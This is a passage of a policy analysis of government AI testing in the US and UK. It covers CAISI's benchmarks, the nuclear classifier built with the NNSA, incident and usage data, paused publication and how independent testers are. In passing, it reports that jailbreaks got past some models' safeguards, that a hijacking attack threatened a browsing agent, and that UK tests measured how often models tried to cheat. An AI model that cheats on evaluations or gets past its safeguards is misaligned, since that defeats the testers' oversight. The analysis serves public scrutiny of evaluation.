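These are reasonable answers to the fear that Meta will learn its rivals' secrets, but they do less to address the overlap between selling training data and writing tests. CAISSI could check for that by writing 100 chemistry questions that Scale never sees. If the models of Scale's customers did unusually well on Scale's questions compared with CAISSI's, and other companies' models didn't, the agency would have reason to distrust the benchmark. In its announcement, Scale credits the government with help on scope and categories but mentions no check of this kind.

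Other governments may come to depend on the same supplier. Scale AI (2025) announced an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute a year before DualChem appeared. Two institutes that use one company's tests could get matching results because of mistakes in those tests.

### Engineers' time

Company engineers prepare models for testing, including versions with reduced safeguards, and help testers work out why a run failed. They may also tell testers what the company found in its own tests.

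A company's engineers can help an agency find faults in its tests. For example, an agent might solve only 30% of a set of hacking tasks because the agency's software cuts off the model's longer replies. If an engineer from the company notices this in the records and the agency fixes it, the score might rise to 45%. Testers can confirm the effect by running the same tasks with and without the change. They also need to look for similar faults in their tests of other models, or the scores will favor the companies with the most helpful engineers. Even small suggestions can affect results, as Z.ai's published prompt did for GLM-5.2's mathematics scores.

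How hard a company's engineers try to get a good score probably depends on what the test is for. If a purchasing department is comparing products, the company wants a high score and will send its best people. If the test measures how much the model helps with weapons, a high score could delay a release. An engineer who sees that the agency's software is limiting the model's performance then has a reason to keep quiet, and can do so without lying. An agency can make this harder by asking the company in writing for the best score its own staff have obtained on similar tasks, and how they got it. OpenAI's statement to METR about its internal results was a weaker version of such a disclosure, because it gave no scores.

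### The NIST consortium

Many more companies contribute through a consortium that NIST announced in November 2023, which brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026, NIST renamed it from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The change continued what FedScoop called a "trend away from safety", towards measurement that promotes AI development. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), contribute expertise, products, data or models, and work in six task groups.

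| Task group | What it is to produce |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose |
| Annotation for risks and validity | Tools for NIST's ARIA programme, which assesses AI's risks and effects |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked list of gaps and open questions in the science of testing |
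| BENGAL | With the intelligence research agency IARPA, ways to reduce false information, leaks, bad reasoning and openness to attack in language models |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared knowledge of how to measure risks in these fields |

The first group probably offers companies the most influence. Its "zero drafts" are meant to be as thorough as possible before they go to the private bodies that write standards, and people who edit a thorough draft tend to keep most of it. If a draft let a developer define the purpose for which testers judge its system, the developer could choose a purpose narrow enough to pass. A hospital that uses the system more broadly would want a different rule, but it could ask for one at that stage only if it had someone in the group.

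NIST vets applicants and then admits them on a "first-come, first-served" basis, which doesn't balance developers against the people who buy or study their products. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* adds that individuals can't join, and that an organisation must name everyone who works on the consortium's business, even briefly. This is easier for a developer with a policy department than for a small charity.

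Members may describe their role in public only in wording that NIST has approved, which includes a statement that NIST does not endorse their products. The rule stops a company from using its membership as an advertisement. But members must also submit any opinion article to NIST for clearance before publishing it, so a member who thought one company had taken over a task group might find it hard to say so.

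### Comments on draft guidance

Companies that don't join the consortium can still send the agency written comments. CAISI asked for comments on NIST AI 800-2, its draft advice on benchmark tests, and accepted anything from a marked-up copy to a list of points. It asked which practices were missing or wrong, and which were already common. Developers routinely run such tests, so they are well placed to answer, though they might also present their own current practices as best practice.

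People outside the agency cannot easily trace one of these suggestions from a company's letter to the final text. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, although it warned that the emails might be subject to public disclosure. A reader could therefore request them, but most people will see only the letters that commenters publish themselves. Princeton University published its comment on AI 800-2, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), written for an earlier consultation.

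Even with both documents, the evidence of influence would be weak. Princeton asked evaluators to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Even if the final text did so, others might have asked for the same thing, or the agency's staff might have thought of it themselves. To show influence, a reader would need distinctive wording or a note from the agency explaining why it made the change. Undue influence would be much easier to spot if an agency published every comment with a short reply, but this would take staff time and might make companies less candid.

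### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, to build a classifier. This program sorts conversations into harmless and concerning, much as an email filter picks out spam. A private company can't easily build one for nuclear weapons on its own, because it doesn't know which details are dangerous and the government can't tell it everything.

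NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs that was safe to share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. To test it without showing the government any customers' conversations, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

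In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. These three figures also show roughly how many harmless prompts there were. All the mistakes were missed concerning prompts, so

5.2% × share of concerning prompts = 3.8%

which makes the share about 73%. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and only about 80 were harmless.

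A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45), so a perfect result on that test does not rule out an error rate that high. Nearly all conversations in real use are harmless, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. If a million conversations included 20 concerning ones, the classifier would catch about 19 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms if it flagged 1% of the rest, or about 100 if it flagged 0.01%.

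Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of its real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The testers' prompts were in one respect a better test than the artificial ones, because nobody had written them with the classifier in mind.

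The NNSA could check the labels on the artificial prompts, but it depends on Anthropic to report how the classifier performs on real ones. Anthropic also wrote both the classifier and most of the test, so both may have missed the same kinds of question. Still, the division of work was sensible, since the government supplied knowledge that no company could have gathered, and Anthropic supplied engineering and a place to use the result. Anthropic planned to share its method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

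### Shared testing software

Some tools are useful because agencies and developers can both run them. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, free, open-source software for running and scoring tests. If an agency and a developer run the same tasks in the same software and get different scores, they can rule out many differences in the set-up and look for the cause in the model or its settings. Both can also inspect the public code of PySyft, OpenMined's software for confidential tests.

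When an agency and a developer use the same software, it is harder to confirm a result independently. If a bug in the scoring code marks correct answers as wrong, both will get the same incorrect score. Occasionally checking results by hand or with separately written software would catch the bug.

### Incident reports

Companies can supplement tests of what might happen with records of how people have actually used their models. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the activity voluntarily. Agencies could use such cases to write more realistic biology questions, based on what people actually ask for.

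The number five, however, is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it depends on how closely the company looked, what it counted as concerning and what it chose to publish. Suppose two developers each have 100 dangerous conversations, and the first catches and reports 50 while the second catches and reports five. A reader who compares the reports will wrongly conclude that the second developer's product is safer.

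An agency could correct for some of this by asking how many conversations the company had searched and by planting test conversations to see how many the company's monitors caught. Without these checks, incident reports are more useful as examples than as statistics. Penalising companies for reporting many incidents would also be a mistake, since the easiest way for them to report fewer is to stop searching for them.

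### Figures on how people use AI

Governments also want to know how AI affects jobs. Senator Kelly's office (2026) complained in June that federal statistical systems "were not designed" to measure AI's effects on the workforce. Developers, by contrast, can see what millions of people ask their models to do.

Under memorandums of understanding, some AI companies now give the US Department of Labor data on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. In Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among them. The data will supplement the work of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the department's statistical agency. Sonderling promised to publish the findings, but that promise does not cover the underlying data, so outside economists may be unable to check the calculations.

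Anthropic has agreed to give the Australian government data on how people use Claude, according to ontargetish's *Anthropic signs Australian government AI deal, will share usage data*.

The American arrangement is voluntary. In May, while the Department of Labor was still seeking agreements, *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, by the business research group The Conference Board, advised companies to consider whether they could combine and anonymise their data, protect trade secrets and explain the data's limits. These steps would protect workers and customers but also let each company decide which details statisticians see. If one company reports on "office work" and another separates accountants from secretaries, the BLS will have trouble combining the figures.

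Even complete records from one company differ from a national survey, as an invented example shows. A country has a million workers, including 50,000 programmers. Among them, 40,000 programmers and 160,000 other workers use AI, so 20% of all workers use it and a fifth of the users are programmers. One developer's customers are 20,000 programmers, who each have ten conversations a week with its product, and 20,000 other workers, who each have two. The company sees 240,000 conversations a week, 83% of them from programmers. A statistician who treated these conversations as representative of the country would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone else used AI.

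The company also can't see people who don't use AI, or what its own customers do with a rival's product. It rarely learns whether a customer later lost a job or got a pay rise. National surveys are designed to collect this kind of information. The Current Population Survey collects employment data from about 60,000 American households each month, and the Foundation for American Innovation has proposed adding three questions on AI. Researchers could then compare employment among people who use AI and people who don't.

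Surveys have weaknesses too. If the 60,000 households had one worker each, an occupation that employs one in every thousand workers would have about 60 people in the sample. If 20% of them used AI, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. A developer might have thousands of conversations a day with people in that occupation. Response rates to BLS surveys have also fallen sharply.

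Surveys and developers' data therefore work best together. The Census Bureau's business survey found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Statisticians could use a survey like this to estimate how many businesses use AI, and developers' data to learn what those businesses use it for. A sudden rise in one developer's figures that didn't appear in any survey might only mean that the developer had won customers from a competitor.

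The Conference Board also warns that companies where AI has had more sensitive effects on the workforce may decline to share data. Suppose 20 of 100 firms cut jobs because of AI. If half of those 20 don't report and all the other firms do, the data will show 10 cases among 90 firms, or about 11% instead of 20%. Collecting more data from the same volunteers wouldn't correct this. FedScoop notes that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab also found the AI companies' own data imperfect. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed making companies report AI's effects on their workforces every quarter. With a legal requirement, fewer firms would withhold data, but employers would still have to judge whether AI caused a layoff.

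The companies supplying the data and the officials receiving it may also hope for the same answer. Sonderling told Axios that he expected AI to help workers and create jobs more than replace them, and companies that sell AI would like that to be true. This shared hope is a good reason to let outsiders check the data, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

### Why companies take part

Developers can learn about faults before their customers do, and a weakness is much cheaper to fix before release than after criminals have used it. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first American agreements in 2024, the government's institute planned to advise them on possible safety improvements, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*.

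Working with a government laboratory also makes a company look more trustworthy, which helps it sell to the government. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that developers were racing for government contracts at the time of the nuclear tests, and that Scale had built its own model on Meta's Llama. Scale can also sell the tests themselves. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build benchmarks like DualChem "over and over again" in any field the government cared about.

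Influence over standards may be especially valuable to companies. According to NIST, CAISI's mandate includes helping industry develop voluntary standards. A developer whose own test methods become the standard has less to change than its competitors. Developers can also argue against rules they consider useless, and they will sometimes be right, since officials who have never run a frontier model can easily ask for expensive tests that reveal nothing.

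### What smaller firms and outside researchers lose

If only the largest companies take part, smaller competitors miss the early warnings and the chance to shape the rules. They may then have to meet standards that suit a company with hundreds of engineers. For example, testing an agent at several computing budgets and having experts mark a sample of the answers would be routine for OpenAI but could cost a ten-person firm more than it spent on the product.

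Until 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had tested only large companies' models. Its agreement with Scale AI that year was supposed to extend testing to smaller developers. Scale said that developers of any size would be able to test their models with it, using methods it had developed with the institute, and then choose whether to share the results with the government. This would have spared the government the cost of testing small companies' models itself. But companies that see their scores before deciding will tend to share only good ones, so officials would overestimate how well models on the market perform. The agreement could have avoided this by requiring companies to decide before the test. The first benchmark produced under the agreement, DualChem, appeared twenty months after the agreement was made.

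Outside researchers are in a worse position than small firms, because they often test products without the developer's invitation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examines the barriers they face and proposes safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Without such a promise, a researcher who tries to get dangerous answers from a chatbot may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Individual researchers can't join the NIST consortium, and they can't check DualChem for mistakes while Scale keeps its questions secret. CAISSI could let a few chemists with no ties to Scale or its customers examine the questions under a confidentiality agreement, which would cost little and keep the questions from becoming public.

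## Who sees the results, and how independent the assessors are

An agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish the scores, as NIST does with face recognition. The security institutes publish much less of what they find, but they report faults to the developer and share findings with other agencies. In 2026 the American centre's public reports on models became narrower, and the White House took closer control of the centre's staff.

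### Faults reported to developers

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how CAISI and UK AISI had tested their products. These accounts are some of the best public evidence that government testing leads to fixes.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser on the customer's behalf. An intruder could have combined them with a hijacking attack to control the agent's computer during a session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

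Anthropic let both institutes attack early versions of its filters. They found several ways through, and Anthropic responded to one by redesigning its safeguards, because a narrow fix would have left similar attacks possible.

A strong argument for telling the developer privately first is that it can fix a fault before criminals learn of it. But both accounts came from companies describing faults they had already dealt with. Suppose testers report 20 faults, and the company repairs 12 and writes about five of those. Readers see five faults, all repaired, and only the company and the testers know that eight are still open. Either institute could publish how many faults it reported each year and how many were still open after 90 days, which would correct this impression without helping attackers.

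CAISI's testing agreements are with American developers, so a Chinese developer may first learn of a finding when it is made public. Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build cyberattacks. If Moonshot learned this from the publication, it had four days to act before the weights were due. After their release, it would be unable to fix copies that people had already downloaded.

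### Use inside government

Findings also go to other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce and, since June 2026, through the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. Outsiders know little about what those agencies do with the findings.

The June action against Anthropic, the best-known case of the government restricting an American model, began with a warning from another company rather than a government test. CAISI's private findings may have shaped other decisions, but outsiders can't verify this.

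Under the order, the government could also know about a problem that the developer doesn't. Budd, a Republican senator, pointed out in his June letter to two White House officials that the director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The agency could have a good reason to withhold one. If a model built an attack using a flaw in common software that wasn't publicly known, telling the developer might reveal that the NSA knew about the flaw, which it might be using against a foreign target. If the agency withheld the assessment, the developer would release the model without a safeguard it could have added.

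### How much the public sees

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only about five reports on particular models, or roughly one for every eight evaluations. The reports covered two joint tests of American models with UK AISI in late 2024, and evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking from that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This ratio is approximate, because CAISI hasn't explained what it counts as one evaluation, and the first DeepSeek report covered several models.

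Every model evaluation on NIST's list of the centre's releases since June 2025 is of a Chinese model. The list is incomplete because it omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which is also a Chinese model.

American models do appear in these reports for comparison. The public learned CAISI's hacking scores for Mythos Preview from an assessment of GLM-5.2. In the Kimi K3 report, the best American models completed 28.5 steps on average of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Readers can therefore learn a fair amount about what American models can do, but not which faults CAISI found in them before release or whether the developers fixed those faults.

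Publishing assessments also lets outsiders compare them and ask about discrepancies. In its July assessment, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench. The two institutes scored the same model at 24% on that benchmark in their report on Kimi K3. The difference may come from chance or a change of settings.

Britain publishes more about American models. UK AISI named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute has also published unflattering results about named products, including how often each one tried to cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with it, which weakens the argument that American developers would stop cooperating if CAISI named them. UK AISI still withholds some results. Its study of open-weight models' hacking skills drew on "internal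 testing" from 2025.

Developers' own model reports fill a little of the gap. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that both institutes had tested the model and listed the subjects CAISI had covered, but it gave none of CAISI's scores. If a developer does quote a favourable result, readers can see what it left out only if the agency publishes its own version.

### What stopped in 2026

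The American centre published several documents after news outlets first reported in 2026 that it had stopped publishing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports on models |
| 26 June | Budd asks the White House to let CAISI publish where possible |
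| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities |
| 13 August | Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asks why some publication has ceased |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities |
| October | NIST, the NSA and CISA publish guidance on incidents, with help from CAISSI |
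| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research |
| 24 November | CAISSI publishes draft guidance on uplift studies |

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, describes the June instruction as a pause while agencies carried out the executive order. The Journal's unnamed sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. They also described a disagreement inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

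Two reports on Chinese models came out within seven weeks, while agencies were still writing the testing framework. The pause therefore either exempted Chinese models or allowed exceptions for them. CAISI hadn't published a full report on an American model since 2024, so the pause can't have ended that practice, though it may have prevented new reports.

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026) made the narrower complaint that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan. The Kimi K3 assessment fits his description, since it covers only hacking. The institutes said they ran a limited set of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, but that doesn't explain the lack of political questions, which require only a chat window. Khanna also asked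 Lutnick to justify two steps reported in the press, CAISI's removal of documents about its testing agreements with companies and a block on publishing its reports on models.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, went further, saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad if research includes the October guidance, and the draft on uplift studies appeared two weeks after the story. The claim is more accurate for reports on models. In early December, NIST's list showed none after the one on GLM-5.3, a gap of about 11 weeks. But almost six months passed between the release of Kimi K2 Thinking and the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, although nobody had announced a pause, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the centre has stopped publishing these reports.

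The public has therefore lost the findings on Chinese models' political content, and by December no new report on any model had appeared for some time. Guidance on how to test continues to appear and is useful to other testers, but hospitals and banks learn nothing from it about the models they are using.

When the government publishes less, companies supply more of the public evidence, as happened with GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in their tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Their finding may well be right, since CAISI and UK AISI had found weak safeguards in other Chinese models,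 but a customer choosing between the two companies would still want a third party to run the comparison.

The rules for testing American models have stayed private too. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the freedom of information law to obtain the White House's testing framework. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

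### Money and leadership

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including pension and office, that budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Leading developers pay their best researchers many times $250,000, so to hire them the centre must persuade them to take a large pay cut.

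A small budget makes a tester easier to influence, even if nobody tries. The centre can hardly refuse a company's offer of free model access, testing software or help from its engineers, because it can't afford alternatives. It also has few staff to check whether that help affected the result.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job after four days. Khanna wrote that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men. But a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

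Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November it still hadn't, and Raman had been doing both jobs for more than three months.

A vacancy in the director's post matters when a developer disputes a finding or a minister wants to delay one, because an acting director who also runs another agency has less time to argue and may have less standing to win. The vacancy doesn't make a hacking test less accurate.

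Burns's case also shows why it is hard to find a director without ties to the industry. People who know how to test frontier models have mostly learned it at the companies that build them. Excluding all of them would leave the government with weak testers, but hiring them raises suspicion that they will favour or punish a former employer. Agencies usually deal with such conflicts by barring new staff, for a fixed period, from cases involving their old company. That is harder when the new hire is the director and only a handful of companies make frontier models.

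### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

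The administration's case is mainly practical. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Other supporters told the Associated Press that being close to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for closeness has some merit, because a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it is held up in the Commerce Department for three weeks of a 30-day review.

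Critics fear that officials will change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The White House might also press for a bad result if it were in dispute with a company. The administration has quarrelled with Anthropic more than once, so a harsh finding about Anthropic's next model would be hard to believe even if it were correct.

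No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a test result, but there is evidence that officials have limited what is published. According to Gizmodo, Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop issuing public reports. His office also refused to release the framework documents. He is now due to oversee some of the people who run the tests, which makes CAISI less likely to publish a finding the White House dislikes.

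The centre was never very independent, since a cabinet secretary whom the President can dismiss already controlled it. Moving its leaders removes a layer between the testers and the President's staff. Britain has a milder form of the same problem, because UK AISI is part of a government department and ministers set its budget. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would protect testers in both countries better than their location within government does.

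### One agency sets and applies the threshold

The main concern about classified testing is that the NSA helps to write the benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and its director also decides which models exceed that threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency has both the technical knowledge and the authority to catch a mistake.

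Assessors can make mistakes without acting in bad faith. Suppose the secret benchmark has 50 tasks, the threshold is 60%, and a model solves 31, or 62%. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the model could easily have scored below the threshold on a different set of 50. An outside statistician would notice this quickly, but a team that wrote the test and is proud of it may not check.

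The Treasury, CISA and White House officials also have a say. That is a real check, but everyone involved belongs to the same administration and is trying to meet the same deadline. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, which might make it keen to see every strong model early, whatever the risk to the public.

### Testers who depend on goodwill

CAISI and UK AISI have the opposite weakness, because a developer can refuse them access to its models. A tester that publishes a harsh report may get less time with the company's next model, and both sides know this even if no one makes a threat.

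UK AISI's record suggests that this hasn't silenced it. In 2026 it published embarrassing findings about the behaviour of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, models from two of its most important partners. Milder influence would be harder to see, such as a gentler sentence in a summary or a test that nobody proposes because the company would object. The institute left company names out of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which could be an example of such influence, or it may have wanted to keep readers' attention on the trend.

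CAISI has published too little to judge its independence. It has to promote American technology abroad while it tests American models. Its reports on Chinese models support that promotion, and an unfavourable report on an American product would hinder it. Publishing such a report would be the simplest way for the centre to answer the suspicion that its promotional role influences its assessments.

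### The arguments for secrecy and for voluntary testing

Some secrecy is necessary. Readers could repeat a successful jailbreak from a full account of it, and an attacker could choose a model from a list ranked by how much each one helps with nerve agents. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, and would share fewer of them with testers who might publish them.

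These arguments apply to methods and dangerous details, but much less to the fact that a test took place. An agency could publish the model's name, the dates, the kind of access it had, the subjects it tested and whether the developer has fixed the problems the agency found. UK AISI already publishes much of this for some models. Withholding the framework documents on security grounds is even harder to justify, because a White House official has described the framework as unclassified.

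Voluntary testing has produced good results too. OpenAI's repair within a day depended on engineers who were willing to listen, and both companies shared details of their filters without being ordered to. A voluntary scheme can also change its methods in a week, while a law may keep requiring today's tests after they have stopped being useful.

The developers themselves want a stronger centre. OpenAI called for this a few days before news of the June pause, and has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. It may want this because a friendly federal tester would help it argue against tougher rules, because the tests find real faults, or both. Either motive would lead to the same request, so the request is poor evidence of which one OpenAI has.

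Voluntary schemes are least effective when a company has the most to hide. In September, President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to the Associated Press, his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

### Proposals for more independent assessment

The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing outside assessors into the classified tests. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, which are private non-profit or university organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and the developers they would assess don't fund them.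 Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive a powerful model early, since the order contains none.

The extra step would cost money and use up part of the 30 days. The plan's weak point is that these centres are independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be choosing who checks its own agency. The NSA also sponsors one of the suggested centres, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres' staff would probably catch a statistical error, but might be slower to say that the threshold was wrong. People also move between the centres and the government, as Fall did after three years at MITRE by joining the Commerce Department.

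Private auditors have a different conflict of interest, because the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. An auditor who finds serious faults may not get the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which Siegel Singh wrote with Nicholas Garcia, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. Developers then couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

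Congress would have to create the clearinghouse, and someone would have to supervise it. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private firms to do the audits partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the same decisions would leave the clearinghouse exposed to political pressure, and whoever controls accreditation decides who may audit. The clearinghouse would also depend on voluntary fees. It could lose much of its income if two or three of the largest developers withdrew after a bad report, so it would have a reason to keep them content.

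AVERI, the non-profit that took part in the Gemini trial, has proposed grading audits. Its four "AI assurance levels" run from a short examination of one system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could see from the grade how much the auditor had verified and how much it had taken on trust, which is hard to work out from most current reports. Higher levels need far more access and staff time, and nobody has shown that the top one is achievable. A careless buyer may also assume that a higher level means a safer product, even though a model that fails a deep audit would have a higher level than one that passes a shallow audit.

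Legal protection for outside testers would take the least effort of these ideas. This protection, called a safe harbour, would cover researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a fault privately and waiting before publishing it. It would add many testers whom neither the government nor the developer chose. Companies would need to put some effort into distinguishing them from criminals who claim to be researchers, and might reasonably ask them to register first. But a safe harbour protects people who test products already on sale, and doesn't give them access to unreleased models or models without safeguards. A company that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it.

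Mandatory testing would make testers less dependent on developers' goodwill. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release, and would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. Under such a law, a tester could publish a harsh report without fearing it would lose access to the next model. American car safety already works somewhat like this, with a federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards.

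It would need a bigger agency. If 25 new models a year each took eight people six weeks to test, the work would come to 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time staff. That is most of the staff CAISI could afford on its present budget, before it paid for any computing or tested any Chinese models. A queue would then delay releases, and developers would press the agency to hurry.

AI testers can't yet say which score makes a model too dangerous to release, whereas car testers know fairly well how an impact injures a passenger. A law that demanded a pass mark would force AI testers to choose one anyway, and companies would train their models to reach it. Congress could avoid this for now by requiring access and publication but no pass mark. A compulsory test would still be only as independent as the agency in charge of it. If that agency answered to the same White House officials, the law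 would give them power over every developer's releases.
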